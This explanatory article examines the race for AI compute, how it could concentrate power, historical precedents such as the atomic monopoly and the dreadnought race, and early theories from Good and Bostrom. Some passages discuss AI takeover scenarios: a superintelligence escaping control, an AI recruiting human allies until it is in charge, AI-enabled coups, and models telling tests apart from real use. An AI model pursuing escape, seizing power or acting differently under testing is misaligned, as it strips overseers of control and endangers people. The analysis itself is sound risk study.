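# The race for AI compute and the danger of concentrated power

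## What a race for compute is and how it could concentrate power

The race for AI compute is the competition among states and companies for the computing power that advanced artificial intelligence runs on. This computing power, or compute, comes from specialised chips in data centres and the software and infrastructure that keep them working. It is the main input to AI, and it is expensive. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the world's spending on AI chips and data centres would approach a trillion dollars a year in 2026, almost 1% of world economic output.

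Some researchers and officials fear that the race could give one state, one company, a few people or an AI system power that nobody else can check, or that someone could start a war to prevent this. Others reply that AI will never confer so much power, or that rivals will stay too close in capability for any of them to gain it. American politicians and executives freely call the competition a "race", but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear intent on racing to the most advanced forms of AI.

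### What compute buys

Developers need compute to train a model, and again each time somebody uses it. During training, they pass enormous quantities of text, images or other data through a network of simple connected units, and adjust the strength of the connections whenever the model gets something wrong. Every adjustment takes arithmetic, so a bigger network with more data needs more compute. Once trained, models do better at mathematics, coding and science when they use extra compute to work through intermediate steps before answering, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote.

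The compute available to developers has grown fast. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, multiplies three trends of the past decade. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on them grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. The product, 1.5 × 2.5 × 3, is 11.25, which the report rounds down to tenfold annual growth in "effective compute".

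The effect of tenfold annual growth in compute on AI ability is much less certain. If each further step in ability requires ten times as much compute as the one before, AI advances one step a year, but if ability rises in proportion to compute, it grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues leave open both possibilities and everything in between.

More compute also provides a larger AI workforce, because whoever holds a trained model can copy it perfectly, including whatever it has learned on the job, onto as many machines as they have. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the size of this workforce at OpenAI, whose GPT-5 model was then producing roughly 19 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would make GPT-5 equivalent to 80 million workers. But on software tasks that take a person an hour,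 GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which gives only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

This range is not a literal count of workers, and it covers only the tasks GPT-5 could do at all. The rest of the argument depends on comparing it with the staff of the leading AI companies, who together numbered something like 10,000. If AI can do AI research, even the bottom of the range would far outnumber the human researchers.

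### Who controls it

Frontier developers, the companies or state projects that build the most capable models of their time, depend on a chain of suppliers for compute. Nvidia designs most of the chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Cloud companies buy and install the chips. By Epoch AI's count, five American firms owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some frontier developers, such as Google DeepMind, are part of such a firm. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Governments decide who may buy the chips, chiefly through export licences.

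The companies that get the most attention hold the weakest position in the supply chain. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Piyush Akimitsu scored each layer on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500; American regulators call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150, advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, and the machines that print the best chips score 10,000. Akimitsu adds that the main worry at these chokepoints is losing an input altogether, which is why governments fight over them. Price matters less because each input is a small part of the final product's cost.

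### From human-level AI to a decisive lead

Fears about the race rest on forecasts of what the compute might produce. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically and militarily useful thinking at least as well as people. Genewein and colleagues use the median human as the standard, while Rendall and colleagues use the most competent humans, so two forecasts of AGI may describe different things.

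Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues count a system as superintelligent if it reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems speed up the development of their more capable successors, whether or not any program rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, so long as the gains from one round add to the capacity for the next. AI that merely helps with research does not meet that standard. If the loop took hold, growth could become hyperbolic, with each doubling taking less time than the last. Compute would still limit its speed, because even fully automated researchers would need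 chips, energy and time to train models and run experiments.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals if it chooses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in 2014. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the holder can also keep that position indefinitely.

### How a lead becomes a danger

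More compute gives more capable AI, which gives its owner a lead. Recursive self-improvement might turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival can close. Rivals who foresee this act before it is too late.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from having a lead to dominating rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, grant that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over a rival with today's systems. But the rival will probably have AI only slightly behind the best, and military strength may still depend mainly on having large numbers of drones and other weapons. Dominating a nuclear power would be harder still, because a state would have to be confident of surviving retaliation, perhaps by finding every submarine and mobile launcher or by building a missile defence that stops every missile. Patell and Guest doubt that this will be possible.

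A government that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage in AI has a reason to act, whether or not the belief is correct. Such beliefs can easily be wrong, because analysts can count a rival's missiles but have no reliable way to measure what its AI models can do. Governments also sometimes treat foreign companies as part of the states where they are based. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts saw Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power after its AlphaGo system beat the best human players of the board game Go.

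Frightened states and companies might respond by deploying a capable system before anyone has established that it is safe. Commercial competition already pushes companies to do this; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of managing risk. They might also sabotage a rival's AI projects through cyberattacks, or start a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over data centres that look harmless, but they are less sure what would happen if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself.

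The belief that a decisive advantage is possible can be enough to cause haste and war, but lasting domination requires someone to actually gain that advantage. Claims about these two risks therefore need different evidence.

### What counts as extreme concentration

Power is already unequal, so warnings about its concentration need a threshold for what counts as extreme. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs, 2026) proposes one with three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power. They must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people. The result must also become entrenched as a "self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

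*Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, defines such concentration more simply, as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. Seizing one government would not meet this definition, since no single government makes all those decisions today.

The two tests give different results for a ruler who could override everyone but leaves them alone. Such a ruler already meets the 80,000 Hours test, because the decisions are the ruler's to make. Stead and Hobbs require the ruler to use the power against people. Their definition also requires permanence, which 80,000 Hours treats as a likely consequence. The broader 80,000 Hours test seems safer here, because if nobody can stop the ruler from changing course, the public could lose its freedom at any time.

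Ordinary market dominance meets neither test. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of AI chip sales at 83% by value in early 2026, and TSMC's share of the most advanced semiconductors at around 90%. Even so, Nvidia cannot disempower a majority of humanity. Its customers can design their own chips, as Google and Amazon do, and governments can tax it, break it up or ban its exports. Companies are also too small. Walmart, which has the largest revenue in the 80,000 Hours comparison, has revenue equal to about 0.6% of world GDP.

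### Where the power could end up

A single state is the most familiar candidate to hold concentrated power. International relations scholars call the world of states anarchic because no authority stands above them, and a state with a decisive advantage could replace that anarchy with a hierarchy. Its own courts and elections might survive, but foreigners would have no vote and, if their deterrents no longer worked, no means of resistance. Patell and Guest use the word "trampling" for the extreme case, in which the leading state ends another country's existence as a sovereign state. This is also the outcome most likely to kill large numbers of people in the process, because the states with the most to lose have nuclear weapons and might fight while they still can.

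A company would more probably gain this kind of power by growing rich. Pay for human labour comes to roughly $50 trillion a year, about half of world GDP, and a firm whose AI replaced a tenth of that labour would earn about $5 trillion, more than seven times Walmart's revenue. That would still be under 5% of the world economy. 80,000 Hours estimates that to outgrow everyone else, an actor would have to start with more than half of world GDP, give up some of its gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading. But a company could escape government control long before that. Adam Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the leading developers already understand their technology better than regulators do and could cut weaker states off from models or compute in a dispute. The outcome would be catastrophic if governments came to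 depend on one company for their revenue, information or armed forces, because they would then have no practical way to discipline it.

A small group could take over from inside a state or a company that already has the lead. Rulers have always needed soldiers to obey, officials to administer and workers to pay taxes, all of whom can refuse. AI could do their work instead, which makes an AI-enabled coup conceivable. AI could also make such a regime very hard to remove, because a strike achieves nothing when machines run the economy, and AI systems could go on enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death. Hadshar cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, as an example of what unchecked rulers can do.

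Finally, the power could pass to an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. 80,000 Hours leaves this case out of its definition but acknowledges that many scenarios would mix human and AI power. Rendall and colleagues include it because a superintelligence that escaped control "might itself become the hierarch", whichever state had built it. It could kill people without hating them, simply by taking resources they needed, and they would have little prospect of regaining control once it was far more capable than they were. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged in February 2026 that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It also found that models had become more likely to distinguish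 a test from real use, which makes dangerous capabilities easier to miss in testing.

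## Naval races, the atomic monopoly and preventive war as precedents

Nobody has yet gained a decisive strategic advantage through AI, so those who fear one and those who doubt it will happen both argue from earlier contests. They most often cite the battleship race before 1914, the four years when only the United States had atomic bombs, and the trading companies that once ruled colonies. None of these ended in world domination, but several led serious people to propose a war to stop a rival from catching up.

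### The dreadnought race

In 1898 Germany, which already had the strongest army in Europe, set out to build a great battle fleet. Its navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, wanted a fleet so large that Britain, with an empire to guard, would make concessions rather than risk the losses of fighting it. He did not expect it to defeat the British fleet. Britain responded by building more ships and, in 1906, introduced HMS *Dreadnought*, which carried ten heavy guns where earlier battleships carried four and was faster than all of them.

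HMS *Dreadnought* made every older battleship obsolete, and Britain owned more of those than any other country. The historian Niall Ferguson, Oxford Internet Institute doctoral candidate Lisa Klaassen and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt treat this as a warning in an October 2026 essay on AI empires in *Foreign Affairs*. They argue that the ship wiped out a century of British advantage almost overnight and let Germany compete. The race that followed nearly doubled British naval spending between 1900 and 1914, just as the government was starting to pay for old-age pensions. They conclude that the contest between Washington and Beijing may depend less on who builds AGI first than on who can afford to keep going.

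The history supports the point about money better than the point about the Dreadnought. Britain would have lost its old advantage even if it had not built the ship, because the United States and Japan were already designing ships with the same kind of armament. Building first gave Britain a lead of more than a year. It then taxed high incomes and land to pay for both pensions and battleships, while Germany's imperial government had little power to levy such taxes. From 1912 Germany gave its army priority over its navy, and in 1914 Britain still had at least three modern capital ships for every two of Germany's.

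The naval race offers no guide to an AI lead that widens through recursive self-improvement, because battleships could not design better battleships.

The Anglo-German naval race is a better guide to how governments misjudge each other. Shipyards are hard to hide and a battleship takes years to build, yet in 1909 British ministers warned Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, when it turned out to have nine. The public took up the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait", and the government ordered eight ships in a year when some of the cabinet wanted four. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, had already suggested that Britain seize the German fleet as it had seized the Danish one in 1807 after bombarding Copenhagen, but King Edward VII told him he must be mad.

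### The security dilemma

Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978) gave the standard account of how such races start. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. This can happen even when no state wants war. With no higher authority to protect it, each state prepares for the chance that its neighbour is dangerous, and its preparations make it look dangerous too.

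According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether a state can arm for defence in a way that others recognise as defensive. A fixed coastal gun is no threat to a neighbour's territory, while a tank division can attack or defend. If defence has the advantage and looks different from attack, states can make themselves safe without alarming anyone. If attack has the advantage and the two look alike, even peaceful states must assume the worst, and striking first becomes tempting. Restraint is also easier when being cheated does little harm and each side expects the other to hold back.

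Britain saw its fleet as protection for its food imports, but the same ships could blockade Germany. This security dilemma explains only part of the naval race, because Tirpitz was building ships to extract concessions. In 1912 the British minister Richard Haldane went to Berlin to seek a limit on shipbuilding. The Germans asked in return for a promise of neutrality in a European war, and the talks failed. The reassurance that works on a frightened rival doesn't satisfy one that wants concessions.

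AI looks worse than battleships on Jervis's second test, because the same chips can train a model to design medicines or to find weaknesses in a power grid. The political scientist Sarah Kreps applies the theory to AI in her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She argues that a rival's AI is hard to measure because progress lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters. Her precedent is the period from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

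Kreps argues, unusually, that if the danger lies in the murky period before AGI, states would be safer getting through it quickly, so long as they can watch each other's test results and computing use. That condition is hard to meet. She assumes a moderate level of transparency, but grants that a state that opens up could lose out to one that hides. The nuclear case she starts from also does not support her argument for speed. American fears about Soviet missiles eased in 1961 because satellites had photographed the launch sites, while the arms race itself was accelerating.

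### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite that October. Many Americans concluded that their country was falling behind. In February 1960 American intelligence forecast that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign. By September 1961 analysts had used satellite photographs to lower the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four, and the United States had been ahead throughout this period.

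The United States continued its build-up after the discovery and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Soviet leaders were now the ones behind in missiles, and the Americans had begun to say so in public. In 1962 the Soviets sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to compensate, and the two countries came closer to nuclear war than at any time before or since. The earlier mistake about the gap contributed to the crisis by feeding the American build-up, though it was not the only cause.

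In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, written for Tech Policy Press, Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder (2026) see the same thing happening with AI. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer repeated the description of it as a "Sputnik moment". DeepSeek had trained its model on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export controls. A committee of the US House of Representatives took this as a sign that the controls leaked, while Chinese state media said that the blockade had failed. Liu and Widder argue that claims about a race are used to justify spending and restrictions, which people then cite as proof that the race is real.

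Their argument explains how a race can continue when the evidence for it no longer holds. It cannot establish who is ahead, or whether the lead matters, because a study of how people talk about DeepSeek does not measure what DeepSeek can do. Most of the Soviet missiles that Americans feared in 1960 did not exist, whereas anyone could download R1 and test it. But satellite photographs cannot show how capable a rival's secret models are.

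### The atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. For the four years in between, only the United States had the most destructive weapon ever made. That monopoly is the closest historical precedent for the lead that people fear AI could create.

Some Americans and Britons wanted to exploit the American atomic monopoly. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the bomb project, wrote soon after the war that if America were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of the bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped to design the bomb, favoured attacking early. Such calls continued after the monopoly ended. In August 1950 the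 navy secretary, Francis Matthews, spoke publicly of starting a war to compel peace. A week later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college for boasting that he could break up the Soviet bomb sites, and President Truman rejected preventive war in a radio address.

For most of the four years, the monopoly was much weaker than it looked. In the summer of 1947 the United States had 13 bombs, none of them ready to use. A team of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them. The stockpile grew to 50 in 1948 and then much faster. But in May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon judged that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, without bringing surrender or stopping the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe. The Soviet Union had lost about 27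 million people in the war against Germany and had kept fighting. Ruling the country would have taken an occupying army, and the United States had sent most of its soldiers home.

Even with its atomic monopoly, the United States had little control over Soviet behavior. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June Stalin cut off the land routes to West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb. He broke the blockade by flying in food and coal.

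Restraint also mattered, though its effect is harder to measure. Truman disliked the atomic bomb, an unprovoked attack would have horrified much of the public, and the bombers needed bases in allied countries. American officials also thought they had more time. In the summer of 1949, the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in 1953.

An AI monopoly would not share all of these weaknesses. Atomic bombs were scarce and could not police a population, but copies of a model are plentiful and AI-run robots might one day do the work of an occupying army. But a country seeking dominance through AI would start from a worse position than Truman did, because his rival had no nuclear weapons, while the United States and China can already destroy each other's cities. The political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks AGI is unlikely to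 change that.

People also cite the atomic monopoly to argue for keeping rivals equally powerful. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, a conversation with the writer Sebastian Mallaby, includes the argument that atomic bombs were used in war only while one country had them, because using them became too risky once others did. The timing is correct, but both bombings took place within four days, at the end of a total war. The United States kept its monopoly for another four years and used no more atomic bombs in war. Deterrence between equals may be safer than trusting the leader's good will, but two bombings in one week are too little evidence to show that.

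### The commitment problem

The United States offered to give up its atomic monopoly. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would control every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mining onwards. Under the plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and America would destroy its bombs only after the system was running. Within days, the Soviet Union proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones first, then setting up controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never put into effect.

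The plan was unlikely to succeed. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in 1945, his spies were supplying American designs, and he did not want inspectors in the Soviet Union. But the dispute over the order of steps was also an obstacle, because each government had to trust the other to keep its word after gaining an advantage. Any agreement to slow AI faces the same difficulty. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, discusses recent books on AI alongside Waqar Zaidi's history of early attempts to bring aviation and atomic energy under international control.

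In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) explained why promises of this kind can fail so badly that states go to war. War is wasteful, so he asked why two rational governments would not agree on the likely result and avoid the fighting. He found two convincing answers. Governments hide what they know about their own strength and resolve, and they cannot always bind themselves to keep an agreement. The second, the commitment problem, explains preventive war. A rising state may sincerely offer its neighbour good terms today, but nothing stops it from breaking them when it is stronger.

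For example, suppose two states dispute a territory that yields an income of 1 a year. Each values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, so the whole stream, 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, is worth 10. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.5 this year but only 0.05 once its rival has pulled ahead. The winner keeps the territory for good. War costs the declining state *c*, whether it wins or loses.

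If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − *c*, or 5 − *c*. If it waits, its rival can give it at most this year's entire yield, worth 1. From next year, it can get only what it could win by fighting then, which is 0.05 × 10 − *c*, or nothing if that is negative. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × max(0, 0.5 − *c*). When *c* is 0.5 or more, this equals 1, so fighting is better as long as *c* is below 4. Fighting is also better when *c* is below 0.5.

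Both states would prefer a permanent half share, worth 5 to each, since neither could expect to win more than that in an even fight and both would suffer losses. But a year later the rising state could cut its neighbour's share to almost nothing, and the neighbour knows it. Powell (2006), who reworked the theory, showed that the same basic mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, lies behind several kinds of war that Fearon had treated separately.

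Germany in 1914 is the usual example of preventive war. Its generals worried most about Russia, whose army and railways were growing fast. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and the sooner it came the better. Historians still dispute how much this fear decided events in July 1914, but it did more to bring about war than the dreadnoughts did.

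Nuclear weapons change the result by raising *c*. A *c* of 4 equals four years' yield of the territory, and no country would give up its main cities for that. If losing them counts as 100, a 4% chance of retaliation is an expected loss of 4, which cancels the gain from fighting. Doubt about whether the rival will really pull ahead also weakens the case for war. If there is a 50% chance that it will, and the declining state would otherwise keep a half share, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 5, or 3.25, and fighting is better only when *c* is below 1.75.

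But the example assumes that the worst result of waiting is to lose the territory. A state that expects its rival to destroy it would accept a far more damaging war. Suppose that destruction also counts, at −100, and can follow either from losing a war now or from waiting. Fighting is then worth 5 − 50 − *c* and waiting is worth 1 − 90, so war is the better choice if *c* is below 44. The risk of war therefore depends heavily on whether AI could disable a nuclear deterrent. If the deterrent will still work, a state can tolerate falling behind. If its leaders believe that it won't, they may see waiting as the greater risk. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory in this way and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

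### The Soviet threats of 1969

China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964. Both superpowers had thought about preventing it, and in 1963 Kennedy had his envoy ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint or parallel action. Khrushchev was not interested. Six years later the Soviet Union approached the United States. Chinese troops had ambushed a Soviet border patrol in March 1969, and heavier fighting had followed. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear sites. Soviet officials put similar questions to other governments, and a Soviet journalist with ties to the secret police hinted at a strike in a London newspaper.

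China took the threat seriously. It agreed to border talks, and before they opened in October its leaders dispersed from Beijing and put the army on alert. No attack came, and it remains unclear whether Moscow ever meant to strike or was only trying to frighten China into talking.

Among current proposals, this case is most relevant to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Moscow's threats in 1969 brought China into negotiations but did not stop its nuclear programme. They also helped to push Beijing towards Washington, which Moscow badly wanted to avoid.

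The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons, while China had perhaps a few dozen and few ways to deliver them. The Soviet Union still did not strike, so an American or Chinese attack on the other's data centres looks much less likely, because each could retaliate on a far greater scale than China could then. States have bombed the nuclear programmes of countries that could not retaliate on that scale. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

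The comparison also fails because the targets differ. China's nuclear programme depended on a few large plants that would have taken years to replace. A data centre is just as exposed, but its owner can copy a trained model to another site in advance. Bombing the building would then delay the next model but leave the one that caused the alarm intact.

### AI empires and company-states

Most of these cases concern leads in weapons, but Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt focus more on dependence. They define an empire as a state whose authority reaches over wide territories and many peoples without their clear consent, and they argue that the United States and China are becoming such empires through AI.

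Ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy, but frontier AI requires energy, minerals, advanced chips and a great deal of capital, and a country short of them cannot compete at all. A few American and Chinese companies control the best models. Poorer countries supply much of what goes into them, including minerals from Congo and Indonesia and data labeling done for a few dollars an hour in Kenya and the Philippines. An essay summarized in Russian in K-News' *Рождение ИИ-империй* (2026) compares this with the nineteenth-century British Empire, whose power rested less on its territory than on coaling stations, the Suez Canal, undersea telegraph cables and the pound. Whoever holds such chokepoints can cut others off. As an example, the summary reports that the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to close its best models to foreign citizens, and that within days the models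 became unavailable worldwide.

An AI supplier's ability to refuse to sell gives it real power over other countries, but this falls short of imperial rule, under which British officials could tax and imprison their Indian subjects. A government that loses access to an American model can still download a Chinese one, and nobody in Beijing can switch off a copy that runs on somebody else's computers. Two of the tightest chokepoints in the supply chain, ASML's machines and TSMC's factories, belong to neither the supposed American empire nor the supposed Chinese one.

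The essay also argues that these empires are unlikely to last, because a great power can have any two of technological leadership, worldwide military commitments and a generous welfare state, but hardly all three. Britain gave up its empire after 1945, burdened by war debts and the new welfare state. In 2024 the United States spent about $881 billion on interest, slightly more than on defence. In a June 2026 working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson describes two races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, in which the only constraints are financial and physical.

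Andrew Watt objects that the essay confuses debts with real resources. A country that borrows in its own currency can always pay its debts, so they are not a crushing burden, though it may still run short of workers, power stations or chips. This weakens the comparison with Britain, which in 1945 needed dollars that it could not print. The essay's contrast between America and China holds up better because it concerns physical limits. America has the chips but an ageing grid, while China has ample electricity but lacks the best chips.

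The essay extends the analogy to companies, presenting OpenAI and Anthropic as successors to the Dutch and British East India Companies, whose directors could deal with kings as equals. Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*, made the same comparison with OpenAI on Goalhanger's history podcast *Empire*. William Dalrymple, who has written four books about the British company, warned in the New York Times that big technology firms were amassing similarly unchecked power. According to Common Dreams, he added that governments still have the tools to break up that power but lack the nerve.

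The British East India Company shows how much governmental power a private firm can gain. *The AI Raj*, an article by the political scientist Allison Stanger, begins with the charter that Elizabeth I granted in 1600, which allowed the company to trade, negotiate and defend its interests. By 1677 it could mint money. Its private army defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757, and by 1765 the company was collecting taxes from Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Around 1800 it had some 200,000 soldiers, more than the British army. Stanger likens this gradual conquest to the rapid spread through the American government of DOGE, the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk led in 2025. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises her warning as one of "permanent subordination to unelected digital sovereigns".

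Unlike the East India Company, AI companies have no soldiers, territory or right to tax anyone. The Company had a legal monopoly of English trade with the East, while OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other and with larger firms. It operated half a year's sailing from London, so ministers heard about its wars long after they began. The AI companies are much closer to Washington, and Anthropic's compliance in June 2026 suggests that a determined government can still command them.

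The likeness is stronger in the reasons the Company was hard to restrain. Members of Parliament owned its shares, the Treasury relied on its payments, and only its own staff really understood its business in India. When it came close to bankruptcy in 1772, the government lent it £1.4 million because a collapse would have hurt too many people in Britain. Parliament began to regulate it the following year, but did not take away its power to govern until 1858, after a great rebellion. The Crown then took over the army, the taxes and the territory, and the change gave Indians no more say in how they were ruled.

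## First theories of a race to advanced AI, 1965 to 2018

Rivals could close a lead in battleships or atomic bombs by building their own, but a lead in AI might widen by itself. This idea goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

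Good's argument gives a reason to expect machines to keep improving without people, but not to expect the improvement to be fast. Suppose the first redesign takes a year and each machine is twice as good at design as the one before. If each redesign is also four times as hard as the last, the second takes two years and the third takes four. If each is only one and a half times as hard, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and the total stays under four years however many follow. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later examined these returns on reinvested intelligence in a long paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

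Good also wrote about a single machine with no rivals. An intelligence explosion spread across many laboratories would change the world without putting anyone in charge of it. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this at length. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide on LessWrong, Hanson doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world.

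### A single power at the top

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the term "singleton" for one possible outcome of such a contest, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can defeat any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that left people alone except to stop them from killing each other.

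Bostrom thought that a good singleton could solve problems that independent states cannot, above all arms races. He also listed protection against extreme inequality among its advantages, because a singleton set up in advance might share the benefits of superintelligence more fairly than whichever state or group developed it first.

A bad singleton would be dangerous because nothing outside it could correct it. When a state becomes tyrannical today, some of its people can leave, its neighbours can intervene or outcompete it, and its subjects can see that others live better. Surveillance could make a singleton permanent. Bostrom nevertheless thought one would probably form eventually, and warned that both creating one by force and trying to prevent one could do harm. Unified power thus entered the debate as both a way to end races and the worst result of one, depending largely on whether the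 world agreed to it or the winner imposed it.

### How a fast takeoff could decide the race

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom explained how one project might gain a decisive strategic advantage. His argument rests on five premises:

1. Once AI reaches roughly human level, it improves very quickly.
2. The leading project completes this "takeoff" before any rival begins its own.
3. Rivals cannot copy or steal the leader's methods in time to catch up.
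4. Superior intelligence is enough to overpower everyone else.
5. The leader chooses to use it.

Bostrom modeled the speed of takeoff as the skilled effort going into a system divided by the difficulty of improving it further. People supply the effort at first, but past a crossover point the system itself supplies most of it, so every improvement speeds up the next. In one illustration, outside effort doubles the system's ability every 18 months before the crossover, and improvement gets easier as ability rises. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and ability grows a thousandfold in under 18 months. If the difficulty stayed constant instead, ability would grow exponentially, without this runaway. Bostrom acknowledged that nobody knew how the difficulty would change.

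Readers debated the argument for an intelligence explosion on LessWrong under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). Grace asked why intelligence should explode when people who reinvest money usually get steady growth. One reader replied that an AI improving its own design would be an entirely new kind of investment, and that modern economic growth would look explosive to someone from a premodern economy.

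Even a fast takeoff need not produce a single winner, because rivals might take off together. Bostrom found that in six military and space technologies of the Cold War, the second superpower matched the first within one to 60 months. A project two months ahead would win outright if takeoff lasted two weeks, but would gain little if takeoff lasted ten years. Grace pointed out that before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar pace, making a close race more likely.

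Followers can usually catch up by copying, but Bostrom argued that they may lose this benefit if they fall too far behind, because they might not understand the leader's discoveries or have the machines to use them. An AI system might also keep its secrets better than a company, since it would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire.

The weakest premise is that superior intelligence is enough to overpower everyone else, since a project with much faster AI than its rivals may still have no army. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who joined the LessWrong discussion, noted that if a project with a billion-dollar budget became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and that even a 10,000-fold gain would give it only a modest share of world output. He also expected AI to be better suited to production than to war, so he thought a government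 was more likely to seize a rich AI company than the reverse.

Christiano's figures look less reassuring now that developers start out much bigger. His billion-dollar project needed a 10,000-fold gain to reach $10 trillion, while a company spending $100 billion a year needs only a 100-fold gain. But his point about confiscation still holds, because a government can easily find and seize large data centres.

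Other readers argued about the Spanish conquest of America, in which Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire with a few hundred men. Sceptics replied that smallpox and many local allies had helped the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, answered that an AI could find human allies too, and might advise one side in a war until it was in charge. This is a fair answer to anyone who imagines robots fighting all of humanity, but the Aztecs and Incas, unlike a nuclear state, could not destroy their attacker's homeland.

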